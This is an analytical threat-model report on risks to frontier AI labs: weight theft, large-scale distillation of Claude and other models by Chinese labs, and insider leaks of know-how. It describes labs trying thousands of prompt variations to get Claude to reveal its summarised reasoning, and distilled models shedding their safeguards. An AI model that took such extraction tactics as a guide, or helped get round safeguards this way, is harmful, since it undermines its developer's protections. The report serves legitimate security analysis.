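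Anthropic's public plans give some idea of how fast its security is improving. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the physical security those environments would need. Its target date for a broad set of security improvements is 1 July 2027. The roadmap also says that Anthropic's systems could plausibly do the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, the model that a state would most want to steal will exist before Anthropic finishes those improvements.

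### What recent break-ins reveal

Attackers without a state's resources can break into a frontier laboratory. Researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). An intruder who gets into a company still has to get much further to reach its weights. For example, one of Anthropic's ten controls separates networks of different sensitivity so that an intruder in one can't easily enter the next. But a break-in anywhere affects a company's rating, because RAND's SL3 benchmark covers the rest of the network as well as the systems that hold weights.

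An incident at Anthropic is more informative about detection. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label training data exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to ai.rud.is, and they never reached the weights. The two weeks matter more than the 90 minutes for assessing the risk of theft, because an intruder with access to the weights could have copied them in nine days at 10 megabits a second. The contractors were working through a vendor's systems, which Anthropic may watch less closely than its own, so the delay is only a rough guide to how long an intruder could go unnoticed near the weights.

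### Has a state already done it?

The public record appears to contain no confirmed theft of frontier model weights by a state. The known losses are leaks. RAND pointed to at least one leak, and possibly a second, that put a leading model permanently beyond its developer's control. It cited reports about Meta's language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024, and attributed neither leak to a state. Accounts of the December 2026 reviews do not mention a confirmed theft by a state either, although people warning of that danger would have had good reason to mention one.

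That record would look much the same if a theft had happened. Meta's model leaked online, where anybody could see it, but a spy agency would keep a stolen model to itself. Copying a model also leaves the original file in place. The public hears of a theft only if the victim or a government notices it and then discloses it. If the chance of noticing is 40 percent and the chance of disclosure after that is 25 percent, the public would hear of only 10 percent of thefts. The true rate may be lower for the best attackers. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

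With a detection rate that low, silence should hardly change an analyst's mind. Suppose that the analyst starts with a 30 percent belief that a state has stolen frontier weights once. After hearing of no theft, the belief should be

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 28 percent

At a detection rate of 50 percent, the same lack of a detected theft would lower the estimated probability of theft to 18 percent. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the starting figure, which has to be based on how capable the attackers are, how much they want the weights and how good the defences were at the time. A low detection rate makes a hidden theft possible, but it is not evidence that one took place.

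### How fast a stolen model loses value

A stolen model gives a state an advantage only while it is better than what the state could otherwise have. For a country without a leading laboratory of its own, the alternative is the best open-weight model. If open models trail the best closed ones by *L* months, the advantage lasts roughly

*L* − (age of the model when the theft starts) − (transfer time) − (time to set it up)

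If *L* is six months, a thief who starts one month after the model's release, copies it at 10 megabits a second and needs a month to get it running has an advantage for about 3.7 months. At 1 megabit a second, the transfer takes three months and the advantage lasts only one. This is the best argument for strict limits on outgoing data. A limit is enough if it delays the thief until similar models are free to download, even if theft is still possible.

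Stealing a model before its release gives the thief a longer advantage. If the thief starts copying the model at 10 megabits a second three months before release, the advantage in this example grows to 7.7 months. Some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it had no plans to release and that employees used heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Stealing an unreleased model therefore has extra value, but that value may be modest, and outsiders can't measure it.

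Stealing a model's weights can also give a thief capabilities that the public product blocks. Anthropic's Fable 5 and its restricted Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters that block dangerous requests. A thief who took the Fable 5 weights without those filters would have the restricted model. How much a state would gain from this again depends on the alternatives. One practitioner, writing on ai.rud.is, considers GLM 5.3, an openly available model, equally capable. If that is right, a state could get much the same thing by downloading GLM 5.3, but this is an opinion and not a test result.

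The formula measures a model's value by its lead over rivals, which fits some uses better than others. It fits a state that wants the best possible assistant for its civil service, since that state loses interest as soon as a better one appears. The value may fall even faster than the formula predicts if a state wants the model to find flaws in other countries' software, because it has to get the model before defenders use similar ones to find and fix the same flaws.

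Other uses of a stolen model produce results that a state can keep after the model is out of date. Early in December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, and that adversaries were already storing encrypted data to read later. Faisal notes that an adversary who obtained such discoveries could in theory unlock large amounts of sensitive data. A stolen model that can find a weakness in encryption needs to do so only once.

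In its August report, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as developers check customers more strictly and defend against distillation, because unrestricted use of a model becomes harder to get by other means. This is plausible for states that have the chips to run the models they steal. Since closing one channel can lead states to try another, an analyst should revise the estimated risk of theft whenever the rules on access change.

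A stolen model loses value over time, but that matters less if the thief can stay in the network. An intruder who stays for years, as RAND says most advanced ones do, can take each new model as it appears. Investigators who find that someone has copied an old model should worry more about whether the intruder still has access than about the loss of that model.

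## Assessing copying through a model's outputs

A state or company that can't get a model's weights can often still distil the model by querying it and training another model on the answers. An analyst has to work out who sent the queries, whether the answers were used in training, and how much they improved the new model. There is now a good deal of public evidence about who sent the queries, less about the training, and very little about how much the answers helped.

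### From questions to a trained model

Engineers call the stronger model the *teacher* and the model that learns from it the *student*. The copier first chooses prompts, usually in an area where the student is weak, such as repairing software. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, writes that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part. The copier sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers, with the teacher's written reasoning where possible. The copier then filters the answers. A program can check whether code runs or a calculation is right, and a second model can grade answers on other subjects. Finally, the copier trains the student to predict the remaining answers, one token at a time.

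Alibaba researchers described such a process in an April 2025 paper. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the responses, and trained smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the result. The paper is one of more than 300 Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

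Let *x* be a prompt and *y*₁ … *y*ₙ the tokens of the teacher's answer. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower

loss = −(1/*n*) Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *q* is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote, given the prompt and the answer so far. If the student gives that token a 10 percent chance, the loss is 2.3, and at 90 percent it is 0.1. This text-only method is called sequence-level distillation. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as widely adopted.

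The original method, from 2015, uses more information. Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A developer who can see all of these, written *p*, can train the student to match them:

loss = (1/*n*) Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) log [*p*ₜ(*v*) ÷ *q*ₜ(*v*)]

The inner sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and the loss reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives one word a 90 percent chance and a near-synonym 5 percent. Its written answer contains only one of them. The copier would need about 475 answers for that position to estimate the 5 percent from text alone with a standard error of one percentage point.

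Anyone can read these probabilities from an open-weight model. *EvoOPD* (2026) notes that closed models such as GPT and Gemini generally return only text. Nearly all the disputed copying of American models therefore relies on text alone.

Training on text alone can still work well. In *BRIDGE* (2025), a text-only method trained very small students better than a method that used the teacher's probabilities. A teacher can also comment on the student's own attempts. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares four ways of using text from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to train a small Qwen model with four billion weights. Before this training, the student scored 24 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest. The best method raised its score to 65 percent and the worst to 28 percent. On a test of graduate-level science questions, even the best method added less than one point.

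### What the copier gets

The student picks up reasoning habits and skill in the subjects the prompts cover. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) attributes much of the benefit to the habits. Distilled models tried several approaches to a problem and monitored their own progress more often than models trained by trial and error alone.

Improving one skill can weaken others. In the experiments in *ReAD* (2026), larger budgets improved the target skill but did more damage to other skills. For the skills that improved most, raising the budget from 20 million to 80 million helped more than raising it from 80 million to 150 million.

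Someone who copies a model through its outputs gets neither its weights nor its training method, so they need a capable model of their own to start from. The original model's safeguards don't carry over either, according to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). In the company's research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about them. Anthropic gives no figures for this.

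A copied model is probably cheaper and weaker than the original on average, as people often say, but it can be better at some tasks. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in April 2026 that copiers can't replicate the full capabilities of American models, as the Washington Examiner reported. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* presents ten tests in which a model had to find and exploit a security flaw that was not public. GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, two Chinese models whose makers are accused of copying Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus on such tests. A copy can outperform the original in places because its developer also trains it in other ways. The results therefore don't refute the accusation of copying, but they suggest that copying doesn't fully explain what the models can do.

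*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) found that training a model on a teacher model's answers made the two harder to tell apart but did not remove every detectable difference. An investigator therefore can't clear a company by showing that its model behaves differently from the one it allegedly copied. Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's outputs. This isn't conclusive evidence of copying either, because the developer could have collected such text from the open web or bought it from someone else.

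### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

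According to the advisory, companies sent requests through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, and resellers that remove information about the user. They also used a grey market of proxy services, known as "transfer stations", that get around the ban on Chinese customers. Teams shared premium subscriptions to save money. When a developer blocked one access route, software switched to another.

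None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The advisory is more detailed than most public accusations, so readers can check parts of it against known dates.

The agencies write that DeepSeek drew on twelve listed models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

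| Listed model | Released | Could it have helped train the original V3 or R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 previews (Pro and Flash) | Spring 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names that don't exactly match any OpenAI product. At least eight of the twelve models came out after R1.

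The agencies may have meant the whole V3 and R1 families. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept releasing models under the V3 name until December, so later versions could have been trained on the outputs of several of the listed models. But the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released on 29 September, too late to count as mid-2025, so either the stated period or the list is wrong.

The mismatch weakens the advisory's account of DeepSeek's breakthrough. The agencies argue that the company's $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. That figure is for the original V3, and only the older GPT models on the list could have contributed to that model. The error also suggests that nobody checked the list against the models' release dates, so an analyst should check other entries before copying them into a threat model.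 The agencies may have merged records from different years, so the error doesn't rule out that DeepSeek distilled the later models. It also doesn't affect the evidence against the other five companies.

The advisory's claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 has a similar problem. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and faced accusations of copying by 22 July (Jamestown Foundation, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*). Anthropic had announced only on 30 June that customers would regain access to Fable 5, after the US government lifted export controls on it (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). Moonshot therefore had about three weeks at most, plus any time before the controls, to collect the data and train on it. Given this timing, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no impact on Kimi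 K3 as a teacher.

Anthropic's own reporting doesn't support the agencies' claim about Fable 5. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which the company published two days after the advisory, reports that only one distillation case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, and Zhipu gave up. The agencies may have other sources, and Moonshot could have bought Fable transcripts that Anthropic couldn't trace to it. For now, the claim about Fable 5 deserves less weight than the general claim that Moonshot distilled Claude.

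The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used. That model is open-weight, so Moonshot could use its outputs without a false account or proxy, and not every entry on the list is therefore evidence of wrongdoing.

The phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" does not allege that the government directed the distillation, as The Next Web pointed out. Awareness alone would have been unsurprising by September 2026, because American companies had been making the accusation in public for months, and US officials had raised it with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne's Reuters report. The phrase is informative only if it means that Beijing knew earlier or knew details, and the agencies don't specify. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

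### What the companies have reported

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This is good evidence of an organised effort to copy the best available model, because ordinary customers don't usually switch models together so quickly.

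Uren reports that a June letter to American lawmakers also named Alibaba, citing 28.8 million exchanges from over 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September report covers seven laboratories and gives counts for five.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Other uses of Claude that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Building systems for model development |
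| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Answering its own customers |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Answering its own customers |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Grading and cleaning training data |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Grading answers |

These add up to about 190 million, about twelve times the February total. Part of the rise may come from better detection. The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count the same exchanges twice, but they are consistent with each other. If Anthropic counted in the same way both times, at least 122 million exchanges came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. That average is below the peak of nearly 3 million a day in the September report. That rate would also mean that Alibaba's daily traffic more than tripled after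 the period covered by the June letter, unless Anthropic had by then traced more accounts to the company.

An exchange with a model may not be used for training. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training, but nobody outside the company knows what share.

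Through some of the forwarded requests, an American firm received footage from cameras outside Chinese military facilities and live passwords from major Chinese companies. The Chinese government would hardly have approved of this if it had known. It may well have known that its companies were distilling American models without knowing how they did it.

The copiers' main target was Claude's written reasoning. Anthropic now returns only a summary of it, so the laboratories looked for requests that would make the model write it out in full. One laboratory tried more than 12,000 variations. Most failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Lambert thinks answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on.

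Anthropic again attributes the campaigns to specific laboratories "with high confidence". The September report describes what the accounts did in far more detail than the February post, but gives less detail on how the company tied each campaign to a laboratory. Shared infrastructure makes attribution difficult. Some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the pool an account belongs to doesn't show which laboratory was using it.

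The evidence also varies between cases. Anthropic believes that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company to collect users' exchanges, partly because the service offers only Anthropic and OpenAI models and none of MiniMax's own. This is some evidence, but a reseller might also leave out MiniMax's models because Chinese customers already have easy access to them. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, so its training data included exchanges that other people had with Claude. Account monitoring would not directly reveal such a buyer, and Anthropic's counts probably miss others like it.

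OpenAI made its accusations in a letter to the House Select Committee on China dated 12 February 2026. It said it had seen accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions, and that it knew employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. It also accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and described "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

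The published extracts don't give the number of exchanges, but they are useful because a second company, looking at its own systems, accused the same laboratory. The September advisory may be less independent, because Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities and the agencies don't identify their sources.

Claims tend to become stronger as other people repeat them. In written testimony to the House committee, Mahmood stated that DeepSeek used a distillation attack to create R1 and that the company's paper described using external data to improve the model. External data can come from many places, so without more detail, that description doesn't establish that the data came from an American model.

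### How much data, and at what price

The agencies' "billions of tokens" sounds enormous, but it is cheap. Suppose a company collects 5 billion tokens at $15 per million, the list price in 2025 for text written by Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models:

5,000 × $15 = $75,000

Uren says Chinese users of the grey market can pay 70 to 90 percent less than official prices, which would reduce the bill to between $7,500 and $22,500. Even the full price would add only 1.3 percent to DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, so the price of distilled data is a poor reason to call that figure misleading. The research and hardware left out of the figure matter far more. The data may be worth much more than it cost, but its value is a separate question from its cost.

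DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in *pretraining*, the first and heaviest stage, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of ordinary text. As a share of that,

5 billion ÷ 14.8 trillion ≈ 0.03%

Such a small share can still matter because it is used at a later stage of training. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge but doesn't teach it to work through hard problems reliably. *Supervised fine-tuning* does more to teach this, using far fewer and better examples. The American developers of Olmo 3, an open model, used about 20 billion tokens for this stage, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Five billion tokens would be a quarter of a similar set. On a much smaller scale, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a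 Qwen model with 72 billion weights.

A large number of tokens doesn't guarantee an effect, though. In February, Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax, which it thought could meaningfully improve a model. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, close to the example above, and Interconnects expected their effect to be negligible.

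The newer counts are much larger. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July were 80 times the number Anthropic reported for it in February. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as Interconnects assumed, they would amount to at least 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of V3's pretraining data. This is only a rough estimate, because Anthropic hasn't published token counts. Still, arguments that dismiss DeepSeek's copying based on the February figures rely on old evidence.

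### How much of China's progress it explains

China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, accused Washington of double standards, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese firms. In July it had already argued that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

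Much of this copying is fair. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes developers openly using distillation to shrink large models and to merge several specialised ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Interconnects reports that American academics and small developers once worried about breaking the same terms of service, but that the worry faded in 2024 after no one took action against them.

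But the ministry's statement, as Xinhua reports it, doesn't address the false identities and stolen payment cards that Anthropic describes. Building on a model its owner has published is different from using a false account to reach one whose owner has refused access. At the July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official, but they made no concrete commitments.

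Washington and people close to the Chinese developers also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources were anonymous, and each side had an interest in its answer.

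Several specialists without an obvious stake in the dispute lean towards the smaller role. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes frontier outputs as an efficient way to get a model started on reasoning, but not as the primary driver of Chinese progress. Lambert's main reason is that developers now get more of a model's ability from *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes its own attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. Producing the student's attempts takes most of the compute at that stage, and a teacher's stored answers can't replace them. A teacher can grade the attempts, but Lambert considers this messy and the best models too expensive for it. He concludes that distillation is becoming less important.

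Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies, because the large companies have plenty of their own data. Yet the biggest campaign Anthropic has reported was Alibaba's. Perhaps Alibaba could manage without Claude and used it because it was cheap. The number of exchanges reflects how much a company wanted the data, which may differ greatly from how much it needed it.

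Independent measurements don't establish how much copying contributes to a model's capabilities. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, but that average combines the effects of chips, talent, methods and copying. The academic experiments isolate the effect of a teacher model, but their student models are far smaller than Kimi K3. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" in its own experiments, which used fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected, but it gives no figures.

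The quantity that matters for policy is

gain = performance with the restricted teacher − performance with the best permitted one

Comparing against a model trained with no teacher would exaggerate the effect of a ban, because a laboratory that lost access to Claude would turn to an open-weight model, which might work nearly as well. Lambert reports that open research projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best.

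A developer could measure the gain by training two copies of the same base model in the same way, one on Claude's answers and the other on an open model's. Anthropic could run that test at a useful scale and publish the scores. Until someone does, a threat model should treat the claim that Chinese laboratories copied Claude as well supported, and how much this contributed to their progress as unknown.

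## Assessing the loss of know-how through people

Training on Claude's answers doesn't teach a laboratory how Anthropic built Claude, but a former Anthropic engineer might know and could explain it to a new employer without taking any files. Courts have tested some accusations of this kind, so the evidence is better than for stolen weights. But most know-how that crosses borders does so lawfully, and a person's own expertise is often hard to separate from a company's secrets.

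### Why insight is harder to guard than weights

A company can keep weights on a few servers and limit how fast data leaves them. At 1 megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take three months to copy out, but a page of text, at roughly 3,000 bytes, would take a fortieth of a second. Someone could also take the same information out in a photograph of a whiteboard.

Algorithmic insight also exists in many places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list researchers' notebooks, chat logs, abandoned code and drafts of conference papers among them. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may reveal a secret method to an employee who is not authorized to see it. Outsiders can work out some ideas just by observing a product, as happened with reasoning models.

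The experts RAND consulted also said that insight includes knowing what does not work. A researcher who remembers which ten approaches failed can save a new employer months of experiments, and the old employer would struggle to prove that it had lost anything.

The number of people who know a secret matters a great deal. If *n* people know it and each has an independent chance *p* of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

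1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.1 percent, a secret has a 39 percent chance of leaking within the year if 500 people know it, and a 2 percent chance if 20 do. This difference is the argument for *compartmentalisation*, giving people only the parts of a secret they need for their work. RAND makes it the central principle of its framework. However, compartmentalisation makes it harder for AI researchers to combine ideas from different teams, which is often how they make progress.

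### RAND's five insight security levels

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's scale for model weights. Each level adds measures to those of the level below and to the protections for weights at the matching level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of important devices |
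| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, monitoring of behaviour, no personal devices |
| ISL4 | Standard state operations | Isolated networks, soundproof rooms, travel rules, reporting of relationships |
| ISL5 | States' top-priority operations | Government-style clearances, no remote work, nobody in two top compartments, living quarters on site |

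To derive the levels, the researchers took the 38 attack vectors from the weights study and added six that matter more for ideas. The six include bugging a room, looking over someone's shoulder, exploiting former employees and *elicitation*, in which a spy draws out secrets through friendly conversation. Twenty experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing, judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which defences would help. The researchers then calculated "gap scores", which compare attackers' perceived ability with the perceived strength of the defences, and adjusted any level that looked too weak or too strong.

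RAND says that the experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many experts thought an attack feasible, not that they thought it likely to succeed. If all 20 called an attack feasible while privately giving it a one-in-five chance of success, it would still get the top score. The panel also had few people who do the work that the rules would disrupt. RAND's breakdown of expertise shows only one participant in AI research and one in AI safety.

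RAND says that even at its top security level, completely isolating insights is "extremely difficult, possibly even infeasible", and that technical controls alone cannot stop employees from letting things slip in conversation. Former employees take knowledge with them and may not realise that it is secret. Planted employees also remain hard to detect, although compartments limit what any one of them can learn. The experts largely agreed that strong protection would be costly, but disagreed about whether it was worth it.

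### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding's case is the most thoroughly tested account of an insider taking AI secrets. Ding joined Google in 2019 and uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). A later indictment raised the number to over 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of chips as one supercomputer. According to the first indictment, from March 2024, Ding copied material into the notes application on a company laptop and converted it to PDFs before uploading it, which helped him avoid detection.

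In 2023 Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Prosecutors said the company proposed in its documents to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reported that Ding's lawyer told the jury he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. The jury convicted him after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government.

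The espionage convictions were overturned in August 2026 because Judge Vince Chhabria found that prosecutors had not proved, as the law required, that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Before the trial, the defence had argued that economic espionage required a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft, but Chhabria ruled that the statute "requires no such government interaction", according to Courthouse News.

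Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to find that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government as early as spring 2023, when he uploaded files, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying the evidence suggested that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Even then, hoping to sell something to a government is different from stealing it for that government's benefit.

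On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today reports $25,000.

The length of a prison sentence is a poor guide to a state's involvement. According to the Department of Justice, Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files from a California company, was sentenced to 46 months after pleading guilty to one count of trade secret theft. The secrets concerned the detection of nuclear missile launches, but the charge does not require a foreign state's involvement.

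State ownership of the recipient doesn't guarantee a conviction. In July 2026, the Justice Department abandoned a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, in the middle of the trial. The dismissal bars the department from bringing the charges again, according to *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley.

### The recording device at OpenAI

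The OpenAI case is much less settled. On about 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), cameras had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who was not authorized to use the room, near it on several dates. Officers arrested him on 9 October.

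Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of intercepting oral communications. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Prosecutors do not have to show that he took a trade secret or worked for a foreign government. But the department's announcement quotes the Director of National Intelligence on protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats", so readers could easily mistake the charge for one of spying.

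Prosecutors cited Alfozan's Saudi connections to argue that he might flee. They alleged that a member of the royal family had been recruiting him for a job on an AI initiative and had written, "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!", according to WIRED reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). They also said that the Saudi government first paid for his wife and son to fly home, and that a Saudi military official later rebooked them. The defence answered that the official was the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem. A job offer from abroad is lawful, and although it could supply a motive, it doesn't establish that anyone asked Alfozan to record meetings.

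The evidence about what he recorded may be stronger. Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September, many of them touching on "what may be trade secrets". Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) summarises these details from CNBC's reporting. The defence says prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, and prosecutors reply that their investigation isn't over.

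On 24 November the judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The ruling doesn't decide his guilt, and jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027. For now, a threat model should list both the recipient and the use as unknown.

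In an earlier case, in 2019, prosecutors charged two Twitter employees with acting as unregistered Saudi agents by giving Saudi officials private data about users, including dissidents. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* also mentions payments from a Saudi official to one of them. Prosecutors have brought no comparable charge against Alfozan.

### Chipmaking know-how

A chip factory's advantage comes partly from thousands of small choices about temperatures, chemicals and timing that its engineers worked out by trial and error. Cases at three leading companies involve quite different recipients.

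| Company | Alleged or proven conduct | Recipient | Outcome | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, Netherlands | Former employees in California took software secrets | XTAL, their start-up | Jury verdict against XTAL in 2018; $845 million judgment in 2019 | ASML rejected the idea of a "national conspiracy" |
| Samsung, South Korea | Staff passed on a process for making memory chips | CXMT, a Chinese memory maker | Prosecutors charged ten people in December 2025 | Local government money helped to fund CXMT |
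| TSMC, Taiwan | A former engineer got details of the newest process from ex-colleagues | Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker | Prosecutors charged three people in August 2025 | None alleged |

The Samsung case illustrates RAND's point about containment. Prosecutors say one researcher copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand before leaving. Blocking USB ports or limiting outgoing data does not stop someone from taking handwritten notes.

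In the TSMC case, prosecutors brought charges under Taiwan's National Security Act even though the recipient was a supplier from a friendly country. They said the former engineer wanted to help Tokyo Electron sell its machines to TSMC itself. A national-security charge can therefore reflect the importance of the technology without implying that a hostile state received it.

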